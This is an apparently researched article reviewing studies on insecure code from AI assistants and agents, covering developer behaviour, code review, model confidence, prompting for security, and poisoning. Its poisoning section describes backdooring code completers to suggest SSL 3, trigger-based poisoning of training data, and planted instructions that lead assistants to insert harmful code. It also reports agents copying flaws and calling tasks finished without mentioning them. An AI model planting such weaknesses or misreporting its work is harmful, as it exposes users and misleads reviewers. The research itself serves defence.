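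People with inline completion also tended to start on the web. Five pasted complete examples, which never triggered the tool's suggestions. Three others typed out code they had just read and often ignored the suggestions because they already knew what they wanted to write. Because many of them had found their code before the tool suggested any, the result of three in ten doesn't show that developers examine inline suggestions more critically. A developer who relies on completion from the first line might accept far more.

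Participants who had the code generator mostly turned to it first, with requests as short as "Generate AES encryption". They skimmed the suggested code for its logic and checked the output. Four of them weren't confident that they understood the code they submitted.

One developer used the generator for the database task but avoided it for the system command, explaining that with a suggestion in front of her "I wouldn't even consider other solutions". She then wrote a safe version of the command herself. This is one person's account, but it fits the difference between the groups.

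She was also one of only two generator users who avoided ECB. She took the suggested encryption code and changed its mode to CCM, which is safe, but kept the fixed key. The other rejected the suggestions for two of the three tasks because he wasn't sure the tool was reliable. He said he would have happily used its code if he had known it worked, so his caution had little to do with security.

A third developer, who worked in cybersecurity, protected the database query and tried to generate a random key. He ran into errors and was short of time, so he went back to the fixed key. He also kept ECB. For the system command, he rejected any input containing `|` or `%`. Oh and colleagues counted this as safe, but the program still passed its input to a shell, where a semicolon can also start a second command, so the true number of unsafe programs for that task may be eight of ten.

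A developer can also choose a safe setting and later replace it with an insecure one. One participant using inline completion started with CBC mode, which the researchers counted as safe, but the call was incomplete and produced an error unrelated to the mode. While he was fixing it, the tool suggested ECB and he accepted. He later got an error about the key's length and accepted a suggested fixed key, saying, "I just used the code that the tool suggested."

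TLS work often produces errors that stop the program, such as a failed handshake or an untrusted certificate. Lowering the minimum TLS version or turning off certificate validation may make the error disappear, which is what a developer who pastes the error message into a chat is asking for. This is an inference from the encryption case, but it's probably one of the likelier ways for an unsafe TLS setting to enter a previously safe program.

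### Unfamiliar libraries and expert developers

Developers often turn to a code generator when they know little about the task, which also makes it hard for them to judge its suggestions. In the survey by Oh and colleagues, respondents most often said they mainly used these tools to produce standard code or a program's skeleton, particularly in an unfamiliar language. When the researchers showed respondents code with an encryption flaw, only 44 of 238 (18%) found the faulty line.

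In the lab, developers reported low confidence in their understanding of the encryption code, yet most found the task fairly easy. This suggests that a tool can make a task easier without giving developers the knowledge behind it. Mousavi and colleagues found that developers who had used the TLS library before tended to handle the TLS version better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

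General security expertise did not help much. Among the inline completion users, all six ordinary developers finished with a safe encryption mode, compared with one of the four who worked in cybersecurity. These groups are tiny, and some of the experts knew little about encryption modes. Most recognized the security issues when the researchers asked about them afterwards, but said they had concentrated on making the program work because time was short.

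Time pressure only partly explains why developers accept insecure suggestions. Yardim and colleagues observed students who had up to eight hours to build a registration feature, and all of them finished in less than seven. Many still put function first and neglected password security unless the instructions mentioned it. They also voiced doubts about AI advice on security, including that it might be outdated, but often copied the code anyway.

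Distrust of a tool is a poor guide to what people do with its code. Someone can doubt a tool in general and still see nothing wrong with a particular suggestion. In the survey by Oh and colleagues, 51% said they often or always trusted inline completions, but only 12% said the same of generated code. In the lab, with different participants, developers kept far more of the generator's unsafe code than of the completion tool's.

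### Warnings about the tool

A specific warning doesn't always stop people either. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, gave 76 freelancers a password storage task under four conditions. In three of them, a manipulated assistant resembling ChatGPT suggested MD5, an old hash function too weak for passwords. The researchers also tested security instructions, warnings about insecure suggestions and official password guidelines.

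All three measures improved awareness of security, but 32% of the people who were notified that the assistant's recommendations were insecure still accepted a weak solution. They believed it was secure, and many were confident of it. If the researchers divided the freelancers evenly, 32% is about six people out of 19, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. To judge how much the warnings helped, we would also need to know how many people accepted the same code without a warning.

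A warning that "this code may be insecure" leaves the developer to work out which part is insecure. Someone who doesn't know that MD5 or TLS 1.0 is outdated can reread the code and find nothing wrong. A warning that names the outdated option and its replacement would probably work better, though the 32% figure doesn't measure that.

### What a second reader notices

Many teams have another developer read each change before it enters the program. Two experiments suggest that reviewers often miss an outdated option unless asked to look for security flaws, and that many miss it even then.

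Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, recruited 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review 160 lines of Java for registering users. The code hashed passwords with MD5, named in a constant near the top of a class. A less obvious flaw was that a database error could write a user's password to a log file. The researchers told the reviewers to assume the code compiled and passed all its tests.

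| Instruction to reviewers | Found MD5 | Found the logged password |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 7 of 33 (21%) | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| Look for security flaws | 25 of 41 (61%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 20 of 35 (57%) | 16 of 35 (46%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist made for this code | 28 of 41 (68%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |

A simple instruction roughly tripled the share of reviewers who found MD5. In their summary, the researchers describe the overall effect as eight times the probability of detection, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change in probability when the starting rate isn't small. The checklists made no significant further difference, even though both had an item for each flaw.

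Some reviewers who missed MD5 were focused on other qualities of the code. Others lacked the knowledge to spot it, which was also the main reason among those who had been told to look for security flaws. Three reviewers who hadn't been told to do so said that finding such flaws wasn't their job. One who had been told assumed that the program could set the algorithm somewhere else. That assumption would be even more tempting for TLS, because a configuration file, the library or the operating system often does determine the version.

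Developers are also more likely to notice a familiar flaw. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, had 146 people review a feature for managing employees' vacations. One version was open to SQL injection, and 52 of 80 reviewers noticed. The other failed to reject a negative number, and only 14 of 66 noticed. Both flaws come from trusting a user's input, but SQL injection is a textbook example that many reviewers recognized.

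The researchers then told those who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind. Thirteen of the remaining 28 people found the SQL injection, and seven of 52 found the missing check. The other 60 reviewers, 41% of the total, still missed the vulnerability, including eight who had mistaken an ordinary bug for it.

Neither experiment included a TLS version. Code that pins TLS 1.0 is probably most like code that uses MD5, because the name is visible and a reviewer who recognizes it can object. An unset version or a missing hostname check gives the reviewer no suspicious name to notice. The two experiments may also overstate how well reviewers perform in general, since the participants were volunteers interested in code review and many others dropped out. On the other hand, the participants had no stake in the software and might have read their own team's code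 more carefully.

### When an agent writes the change

An agent's code often arrives as a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into the project, rather than as suggestions that a developer accepts line by line. The reviewer is then the first person to read the code, whereas a colleague's change has already been read by its author.

The review experiments used changes written by people, so their detection rates may not carry over exactly to agents' changes. But the reviewers, like someone who receives an agent's work, were given a change of moderate length and an assurance that the tests passed. If only one in five notices an outdated algorithm in 160 lines, reviewers are unlikely to do better with a longer change. An agent that copies an old TLS constant from elsewhere in the project may also make its change look consistent, which reviewers tend to approve of.

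Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, measured the security flaws that agents leave for a reviewer to catch. Two agents based on small open models wrote code and used tools for up to ten steps. Of their working solutions, 31% and 34% failed a security test. On the same 80 tasks, the failure rates were 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which was run as an agent. The higher rates are therefore better evidence about small models than about agents in general, but they do show that an agent can produce working code after a series of steps and still leave a security flaw in place.

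### Confident and repeated mistakes

Developers without time to check every line might look for signs that the model is confident, or ask it several times and see whether the answers agree. Rahman and colleagues found that these checks work poorly for insecure code. Both are reasonable ways to catch many factual errors, because a model that is guessing tends to give different answers.

Researchers had 12 models write programs for 899 tasks, each with one set of tests for function and another for security. Of the 38,774 programs that worked, 14,495 (37%) were insecure. For 86% of these insecure programs, all the same model's other attempts at the task, at the same sampling temperature, were insecure too.

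The models clearly repeat their mistakes. If security varied at random from one program to the next, both of the other attempts in a comparison would be insecure only about 14% of the time (0.37 × 0.37). Still, 86% is less impressive than it first sounds, because each comparison involved only two other attempts. Rahman and colleagues found that the task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, and the choice of model only 6%. Asking again about the same task therefore leaves the main cause unchanged.

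A model's confidence in its own tokens was a weak signal of whether its code was secure. When the researchers compared a random insecure program with a random secure one, confidence was lower for the insecure program 61% of the time, where 50% would be chance. For the two agents the figure was 40%, so confidence was, if anything, higher for their insecure code. When a model's six attempts at a task included both secure and insecure working programs, taking the one with the highest confidence gave a secure program 65% of the time, compared with 54% for a random pick. But only 1,305 of up to 9,889 combinations of model and task included both kinds.

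There is a mathematical reason why confidence says so little. The uncertainty in a choice, called its entropy, depends on the probabilities of the options but not on what the options are:

```text
H = −Σ p · log2(p)

TLS 1.0 at 99%, TLS 1.2 at 1%:   H ≈ 0.08 bits
TLS 1.0 at 1%,  TLS 1.2 at 99%:  H ≈ 0.08 bits
Both at 50%:                     H = 1 bit
```

Rahman and colleagues proved that, given the preceding text, a stretch of code can carry no more information about the finished program's security than the entropy with which the model wrote it. When half of programs are secure, determining whether one is secure takes one bit of information. In the first two cases above, the choice of version provides at most 0.08 bits. The model is equally confident in both cases, although one choice is safe and the other is not. Its confidence mainly reflects how predictable the option is in that kind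 of code, and an outdated option can be very predictable in an old program.

Despite the bound, a reader who knows that TLS 1.0 is obsolete can still reject the line. Knowledge from outside the model's writing process helps, and another model can supply some of it. Rahman and colleagues had a second model score each finished program twice, once as a security reviewer and once as a style reviewer, and looked for code that only the security reviewer would change. When there was a choice, this method picked a secure program 74% of the time. Asking the second model whether the program had a vulnerability worked equally well for choosing, but didn't identify the faulty line.

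The tasks covered many kinds of flaws, and one that the researchers wrote themselves involved certificate verification, but they report no separate result for TLS versions. The entropy argument applies to any option, but the 86% is an average, and the figure for a protocol constant could be higher or lower. A greedy decoder will produce the same constant every time it receives the same prompt, so getting the same answer repeatedly is not evidence that the version is safe.

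## Can someone make a model prefer the insecure option on purpose?

Poisoning means deliberately altering a model, or the data it learns from, so that it gives outputs an attacker wants. In experiments, researchers have poisoned code-suggestion models to suggest SSL 3 or code that turns off certificate validation. Searches of public reports up to December 2026 found no case of anyone poisoning a coding model to suggest insecure options outside a laboratory.

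### Why an attacker might choose an old version

An old protocol version looks like an ordinary mistake. For many years, developers have written `PROTOCOL_SSLv3` and `PROTOCOL_TLSv1` for innocent reasons, so a reviewer who finds one will probably correct it without asking how it got there. *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) calls this plausible deniability, the extent to which a weakness could pass as unintentional if discovered.

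From 2006 to 2008, the copy of OpenSSL that came with the Debian operating system had a flaw in its random number generator. A maintainer had removed some lines that a debugging tool flagged as probable bugs. This left the generator with only 15 bits of unpredictability, or 32,768 possibilities, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The change appears to have been an accident, but a saboteur could have made the same change and given the same explanation.

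Schneier and colleagues also rate weaknesses by how easy they are to exploit and whether the saboteur can keep other people from exploiting them. An old TLS version does poorly on both counts. The saboteur has to intercept the victim's traffic, the server or the platform may refuse the old version, and anyone else who can intercept the traffic can exploit the same weakness. Disabling certificate validation leaves a program more exposed and is just as common as an honest mistake, so a saboteur might well prefer it.

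### An altered completer and SSL 3

In 2020, Schuster and colleagues poisoned code completers either by altering a finished model directly or by altering only part of the public code a model learned from. Their main completer, based on GPT-2, had little more than 100 million parameters.

The table shows what happened when Schuster and colleagues altered the model directly. One target was Remi, the web library from the earlier test of the unaltered model.

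| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of SSL 3 in Remi, attack aimed at Remi | 6.0% | 98.2% |
| Probability of SSL 3 in Remi, attack aimed at all projects | 6.0% | 100% |
| Average probability of SSL 3 in four files from other projects, attack aimed at Remi | 12.4% | 0.7% |
| Correct name among the top five suggestions, general test, attack aimed at Remi | 92.6% | 91.6% |

In files outside Remi, the altered completer was less likely than the original to suggest SSL 3. Anyone who tested it only on those files would have concluded that it had become safer. The small loss of general accuracy would also have been hard to notice in everyday use.

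In a larger test, the researchers took files from many projects and inserted a line in each that sets the protocol version. SSL 3 was the original completer's first suggestion in 2.2% of cases. This rose to 93.0% when they altered the model and 90.5% when they altered only the training data. Even before the attack, SSL 3 was among the top five suggestions in 91.2% of cases. The completer had already learned the option from public code, and the attack mostly moved it up to first place.

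Confining the effect to one project was harder than it appears from the Remi figures. When the researchers altered models directly, SSL 3 became the first suggestion in an average of 69.6% of cases across several target projects and 0.8% elsewhere. When they altered only the training data, the averages were 46.3% and 25.0%, which means much of the effect spread to other people's code.

Schuster and colleagues also tested ways to detect or undo the poisoning. Two methods for finding the altered SSL files wrongly flagged 18–57% of harmless ones, even though the researchers supplied examples of the attacker's own files. Repairing the model worked better. Removing its least active parts and retraining it on clean code cut the average probability of SSL 3 from 91.5% to 2.1% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The same repair on an older type of completer left the probability at 33.7% and lowered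 accuracy by six points.

In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) showed that similar attacks work on larger code models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters. One planted flaw was disabled certificate validation, which is a closely related problem, but none involved an outdated TLS version. The researchers altered 1–5% of the data in a final round of training, a far larger share than an outsider could expect to control in the main phase.

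### How much altered data it takes

Earlier research on the main training phase usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which would make poisoning harder as training sets grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of altered documents mattered, rather than their percentage of the data. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study.

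The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 altered documents were enough to plant the behavior they were testing, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

In the main experiment, the models produced gibberish after a particular phrase. In smaller ones, they switched from English to German or complied with harmful requests. None of the experiments planted insecure code. Anthropic says in its summary that it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more complex behavior such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switching.

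There is another reason why 250 documents may be a poor guide to TLS versions. The test phrase had almost no other use in the training text, so the altered documents had little competition. A general preference for TLS 1.0 would have to compete with every ordinary example of a newer version. Suppose a training set contains 100,000 lines that choose a current version, and an attacker adds 250 that choose an old one:

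```text
250 / (100,000 + 250) ≈ 0.25%
```

If the model's probabilities roughly follow these shares, the old option gains only about a quarter of a percentage point. This calculation leaves out the surrounding code, which also matters, but it suggests that changing a common choice for everyone takes much more data than planting a response to a rare phrase.

Researchers have since produced more harmful behavior in small models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got small agents to run an attacker's command by altering 0.1% of the training text. The effect survived later training on clean data and grew with model size. In the most successful setup, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts. However, 0.1% of that training set is about 100 million tokens, more than 200 times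 the text in the 250 documents. Some effect remained when only 0.0005% of the training text was altered.

There is less evidence on whether altering a small amount of data is enough for models that work with code. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports success rates above 80% with 0.09% of the data altered, but only for small models that describe code rather than suggest it.

Altered text affects a model only if it gets into the training set, and Anthropic considers getting it there the attacker's main difficulty. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that outsiders could do this by posting text on public web pages. They also stress that researchers need to estimate how much of that text survives crawling and filtering, which earlier studies had ignored.

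### Cases outside the laboratory

People have openly tried to damage models through their training data. Poison Fountain, a campaign launched in January 2026, supplies AI companies' web crawlers with code containing subtle logic errors, according to SC Media. Futurism reports that it calls on website owners to take part. The campaign aims to make models worse in general, not to make them prefer an insecure setting, and it is unclear whether it has affected any model.

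DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the closest thing to a suspicious coding model. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases under normal conditions, and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, although this detail had no bearing on the programming task.

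CrowdStrike, a security company, tested 121 such variations of the prompt with 250 answers each, so 27.2% means 68 answers. It relied on another AI model to identify the vulnerable ones. The most extreme of 121 results is usually partly due to chance, but several political terms had statistically significant effects, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

The company doesn't know the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have given it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its code. If so, particular words can lead a model to write worse code without anyone having planned it.

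Some attacks on coding assistants resemble poisoning but leave the model unchanged. OECD's *AI Code Assistants Exploited for Backdoor Injection and Malware Generation* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes attackers planting instructions in outside material. An assistant that reads this material while working may then insert harmful code.

The lack of known poisoning cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attack could look like a series of ordinary mistakes. But attackers may have little reason to try. In the Java experiment, all of GPT-4's socket programs lacked hostname verification even without sabotage, so poisoning could not have raised that rate.

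### Telling sabotage from an accident

A poisoned model and a clean one can write exactly the same line. The earlier invented example shows how little that line reveals about its cause. There, a clean model that samples its output wrote the old option 20% of the time in a neutral file and 71% of the time in a legacy-looking one. Suppose also that one model in 1,000 is poisoned, and that a poisoned model writes the old option 95% of the time in either file. After a single old suggestion, the odds that the model is poisoned are:

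```text
Neutral file:  (1 : 999) × (0.95 : 0.20)  →  about 0.5%
Legacy file:   (1 : 999) × (0.95 : 0.71)  →  about 0.1%
```

In the legacy file, the suggestion barely changes the initial probability of 0.1%. An outdated option is therefore the weakest evidence of intent when it appears in an old program.

Repeated insecure suggestions are stronger evidence of tampering than a single one, but still limited evidence, because clean models repeat their mistakes too. A model that kept writing SSL 3 where comparable models wrote a current TLS version would be more suspicious. Even then, an investigator would probably need the training data or a trusted earlier copy of the model to establish the cause.

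Yan and colleagues developed a scanner that checks whether a model keeps producing the same insecure code from prompts that normally lead to secure code. The scanner flagged all 84 poisoned models with 7 billion parameters, but also about 7% of the clean ones. If only one model in 1,000 were poisoned, about 99% of the models it flagged would be clean. Someone also has to specify in advance which weakness to look for. And because the scanner examines only a model's output, it might flag a clean model that had learned a strong preference for insecure code from old code.

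A rule that rejects `PROTOCOL_SSLv3` in finished code catches the line whether it came from an attacker, an old tutorial or the developer. It also works in a project that an attacker has targeted, such as Remi, where a general test of the altered completer could have missed the problem.

Such a rule catches only the patterns it covers, and some of the attacks that Yan and colleagues reproduced disguised flaws to get past scanners. Newer models are much better at recognizing these flaws. GPT-4 identified 12% of the samples designed to fool it, while GPT-5 mini identified about 95%. Disguising a flaw also makes it harder for an attacker to deny intent, because strangely written code looks less like an honest mistake. An old TLS version under its usual name could pass for a mistake, but a checker can find it easily.

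The cause of an insecure line still matters after someone has found it. If the model suggested it by accident, correcting the setting and searching for copies may be enough. If someone poisoned the model, its other suggestions are suspect too, including those for settings nobody thought to check.

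## Does the model know better, and does asking for security help?

Current models usually have the knowledge to avoid an option such as TLS 1.0, but often apply it only when a developer asks for secure code. How much asking helps varies widely. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a plain request for secure code raised the share of safe programs from 22% to 84%. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) found that a similar request lowered the share of flawed programs only from 65% to 61%. Neither study measured TLS versions.

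### Two explanations for an insecure suggestion

A model that writes TLS 1.0 may lack the knowledge that this version is unsafe. Or it may have the knowledge and not use it, because the request says nothing about security and the old option is a likely continuation of the code. The two explanations predict different results:

| What the developer does | If the knowledge is missing | If the knowledge is unused |
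|---|---|---|
| Asks for secure code | Little changes | The code improves |
| Asks the model to review its own code | The model misses the flaw | The model finds the flaw |
| Names the weakness to avoid | It helps only if the name gives the answer away | It helps more than a general request |

The right explanation can differ from one option to another. Missing knowledge is unlikely to be why current models write TLS 1.0, which was withdrawn years before their training cutoffs. If an option was withdrawn after the cutoff, a reminder about security can't help unless it includes the new rule.

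A model's success at reviewing code is also weaker evidence than it seems, because recognizing a flaw in finished code is easier than anticipating it. The model may catch a flaw in review and still make the same mistake when asked to write secure code.

### A request that helped a great deal

Xu and colleagues gave six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 142 programming tasks in each of three languages. Each model did every task three times, once with no mention of security, once with a plain request for secure code, and once with a list of weaknesses to avoid. Another model compiled each list by reading the task and picking likely entries from the CWE catalogue.

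| Programs judged safe | C++ | Java | Python | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 8% | 40% | 17% | 22% |
| Plain request | 90% | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| Likely weaknesses named | 96% | 93% | 98% | 95% |

The plain request contained no technical advice, yet it reduced the number of unsafe programs by about four-fifths. This is good evidence that the models already had most of the knowledge they needed.

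The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because some of the tasks explicitly ask for something unsafe, whereas a request for a TLS connection doesn't normally specify TLS 1.0. One task tells the model to copy a long string into a ten-character buffer with `strcpy`, a C function that doesn't check whether the text fits. Following that instruction produces an unsafe program, so the 22% partly measures whether the model follows instructions.

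The measurement is also imprecise. A small language model, trained on code from the same collection of tasks, classified each program as safe or unsafe, and nobody ran the programs. When people checked 142 generated Python programs, their verdicts matched the model's 84% of the time. Errors of that size are unlikely to explain a gain of 62 percentage points, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

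Tests that ran the code found smaller gains, although they used open models instead of commercial ones. On CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks, six open models each made ten attempts per task. The share of tasks with at least one attempt that worked and was secure rose from 50% to 62% with the plain request, and to 70% with the weaknesses named. On BaxBench, which asks for the complete server side of a web application, one open model rose from 34% to 37% with the plain request, and to 42% with the weaknesses named.

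Smaller models needed more specific help. On the original tasks, four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters wrote safe code in about 18% of their first drafts. The plain request for secure code raised this only to 34%, but listing the likely weaknesses with descriptions and remedies raised it to 91%. The names of those weaknesses alone gave 88%, whereas descriptions of randomly chosen weaknesses gave 44%. These models could evidently write the safe code but often failed to identify the relevant weakness from a general request. A larger model had identified the likely weaknesses for them, so both explanations are partly right here.

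### A request that barely helped

To test security instructions, Blain and Noiseux had five models answer 50 prompts with and without being told to follow security best practices, guard against integer overflow and write production-ready code. The instructions reduced the number of flawed programs from 162 to 152 out of 250. Mistral Large improved by 12 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't change, and Llama 3.3 got slightly worse. Blain and Noiseux counted the flaws with an analyzer from Cobalt AI, a company they founded.

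If we treat the programs as independent, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 12 points fewer flawed programs to 4 points more. The true gain could be zero or several times the measured one, but it is very unlikely to be near 62 points.

One line of C illustrates the most common kind of flaw:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The code reserves memory for `n` integers by multiplying `n` by the size of an integer. If `n` is large enough, the result exceeds the largest number the arithmetic can represent and wraps around to a small one. The program then reserves too little memory and may write past the end of it. To prevent this, the programmer has to check `n` before the multiplication. Integer overflow flaws were about as common with the security instruction as without it, even though the instruction specifically mentioned them. Results for authentication and cryptography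 improved modestly.

The analyzer may overstate the danger. It flags the line if any value of `n` could cause an overflow, even if the rest of the program would never allow that value. It also assumes 32-bit arithmetic, so some of the flagged lines would be harmless on a 64-bit computer, where multiplying an ordinary 32-bit count by the size of an integer doesn't overflow.

The same models then reviewed 89 of their own programs that the analyzer had proved flawed, and identified 70 of them (78.7%) as vulnerable. The rate ranged from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. This suggests that the models can recognize flaws that they don't avoid when writing code. But every program in the test was flawed, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%.

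### Why the two results differ

| | Xu and colleagues | Blain and Noiseux |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, used in August 2026 | Five older ones, including GPT-4o |
| Example of a fix | Replace an unsafe call | Add a check before a multiplication |
| Judge of security | Small trained model | Cobalt's analyzer |
| Unsafe without a request | 78% | 65% |
| Unsafe with a request | 16% | 61% |

The kind of fix probably explains part of the gap. Functions known to be unsafe, such as `strcpy`, have well-known replacements, so a general reminder is enough to get the model to use one. The line with `malloc` contains no such function. Blain and Noiseux attribute the models' habit of leaving out the check to C programs on the internet, which overwhelmingly omit it too.

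The Copilot experiment by Mousavi and colleagues had a similar result. A follow-up request corrected 13 of 14 version misuses, where the fix is only a named option, but fewer than half of the missing hostname checks, where the fix takes extra lines of code.

Differences between the models may explain much of the rest. Xu and colleagues tested models one or two generations newer, which may respond better to a general reminder. Separating the two causes would require giving both sets of tasks to the same models and scoring them in the same way.

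### Security requirements for 400 web applications

Agents that build whole applications also respond to security instructions. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, wrote specifications for 100 web applications and had two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, build each one twice, once with a paragraph of mandatory security requirements at the end of the prompt and once without. The requirements included salted password hashing with bcrypt or Argon2, secure cookie settings and protection against SQL injection, but they didn't mention TLS.

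| Result for 200 applications each | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner findings | 4,019 | 2,702 |
| Serious findings in the application's own code | 103 | 54 |
| Serious warnings about outside libraries | 198 | 344 |
| Average number of libraries declared | 3.1 | 6.4 |

After adjustment for the language and complexity of the application, the paragraph reduced findings by 35% (95% confidence interval: 29% to 40%). The effect was similar for both agents. Most of the reduction was in findings about missing security headers, cookie settings and error messages that reveal too much. Many of these findings concern short settings with standard names, much like a minimum TLS version.

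The findings are scanner reports that nobody confirmed as exploitable. The paragraph also named bcrypt and Argon2, so the improvement doesn't prove that the agents would have thought of them after a general reminder.

Agents also added more libraries when given the paragraph of requirements, often because they treated them as features to build. Among 38 pairs of applications that had no users or accounts, 36 of the versions with the paragraph included a login or session library, compared with 17 of those without it. Serious warnings per library didn't rise, but more libraries meant more warnings overall.

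The choice of library seems to matter a lot. Among the applications built with the paragraph, 79 used certain password, session or database libraries. All 67 that included at least one library with a complex build process had serious warnings, while the 12 that used simpler equivalents had none. Andročec noticed this pattern only afterwards and didn't assign the libraries at random, but it suggests that a prompt should name the preferred library as well as the goal. For TLS in Python, that would mean naming `create_default_context()`.

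Instructions may help less when an agent changes an existing program, because someone has already chosen most of the settings. Andročec cites SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests for real projects, where hints about the vulnerability didn't solve the problem.

### Unsafe code nearby

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested directly how existing code affects agents. They removed the code from 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory flaw had once existed and asked agents to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project was safe in one version of the task and unsafe in the other.

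With unsafe code nearby, the five agents wrote secure code 35 percentage points less often on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%. When the prompt also asked for security best practices, its rate rose to 100% with safe code nearby and 68% with unsafe code, so the agent still sometimes copied the flaw. By contrast, asking agents to follow the project's existing style widened the gap between safe and unsafe surroundings for all five.

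The agents often had the relevant knowledge. When the researchers asked three of them whether their flawed code contained any bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 64–76% of cases. When asked why they had written the code that way, in 75–79% of cases they said they had followed similar code elsewhere. But without such questions, each agent warned about the flaw in at most 12% of its vulnerable answers.

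These were memory flaws, and an agent may recognize an obsolete TLS constant more easily. But if the same thing happens with TLS, an agent working in a program full of `PROTOCOL_TLSv1` could use it again even when asked for secure code. It would then report the task as finished without mentioning the version.

### Repeated review can help or harm

If models can find flaws they have just written, having them review the code before anyone uses it should help. Xu and colleagues tried this with the four small open models. Each wrote a draft and diagnosed its weaknesses, then revised the code in a new session. The share of safe programs rose from 18% to 55%, compared with 34% when the same models were given a plain request. The review did better in eight of the twelve combinations of model and language, worse in three and equally well in one.

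In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025) tested repeated revision on a larger scale. Five open models wrote programs for 1,404 prompts in eight languages and revised them three times. The share of secure programs rose from 70.7% to 79.4%. The first revision added 6.0 percentage points, the second 1.7 and the third 1.0. In later rounds, 1–2% of the programs went from secure to insecure.

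Before each revision, the models received a scanner's list of the weaknesses it had found, although this process is often called self-review. The same scanner then graded the revised code, so a change that stopped triggering its rules without fixing the weakness still counted as a repair. Even with these advantages, the number of insecure programs fell by only about 30%.

Repeated revision can make code less secure. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025), GPT-4o rewrote ten programs that experts and scanners had found secure, revising each one ten times under each of four kinds of prompt.

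| What the prompt asked for | Flaws found over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| New features | 158 |
| Better performance | 124 |
| General improvement | 67 |
| Better security | 38 |

Prompts about security introduced the fewest flaws, 38, of which about eight were cryptographic mistakes. Asking for security can remove outdated options but can also introduce them, since the model sometimes added deprecated ciphers while trying to make the code more secure.

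Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, found a similar problem in 96 series of revisions by GPT-4o. After ten rounds, 43.7% of the programs had more flaws than at the start. When the prompts explicitly asked for stronger security, 28.6% did.

In both experiments, the researchers kept asking the model for changes whether or not anything was wrong. Shukla and colleagues checked the code after every round, but only to count the flaws, and gave it back to the model uncorrected. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to a single review that stops when it finds nothing, but they show why a reviewer's false alarms matter. Suppose that 125 of 1,000 TLS settings are unsafe, and a model flags 79% of these but also 20% of the safe ones. The 20% is invented, because neither Blain and Noiseux nor Sun and colleagues measured false alarms. The model would flag about 99 unsafe settings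 and 175 safe ones, so an agent that changed everything it flagged would mostly be rewriting good code.

### Standing instruction files

Many agents start every session by reading a file of project instructions, typically called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. A team can put its security rules there once, so nobody has to remember them for each task. Few teams seem to do this. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 2,303 such files and found that 75.9% covered testing but only 14.8% covered security.

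Fixed security text in the prompt can work well. Andročec's experiment used the same requirements for every application. In *Specification Before Generation*, Dhuri (2026) placed a 267-word preamble before 50 programming tasks for finance, healthcare and insurance. The preamble reduced scanner findings for all five models tested. When the results with and without the preamble differed, the version with it was better 95 times out of 100.

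The evidence is much weaker when the text is in a project file. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested four agents on small projects with and without a file adapted from that preamble. In both cases, the agents produced no real bugs of the kinds the study checked for, so the test couldn't show a benefit.

One rule in the file required idempotency keys, which let a server recognize a repeated request, while another required agents to follow the task exactly. Codex CLI added the keys even though they weren't part of the tasks, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores barely changed. A strict TLS rule could cause a similar conflict when the task is to connect to an old device.

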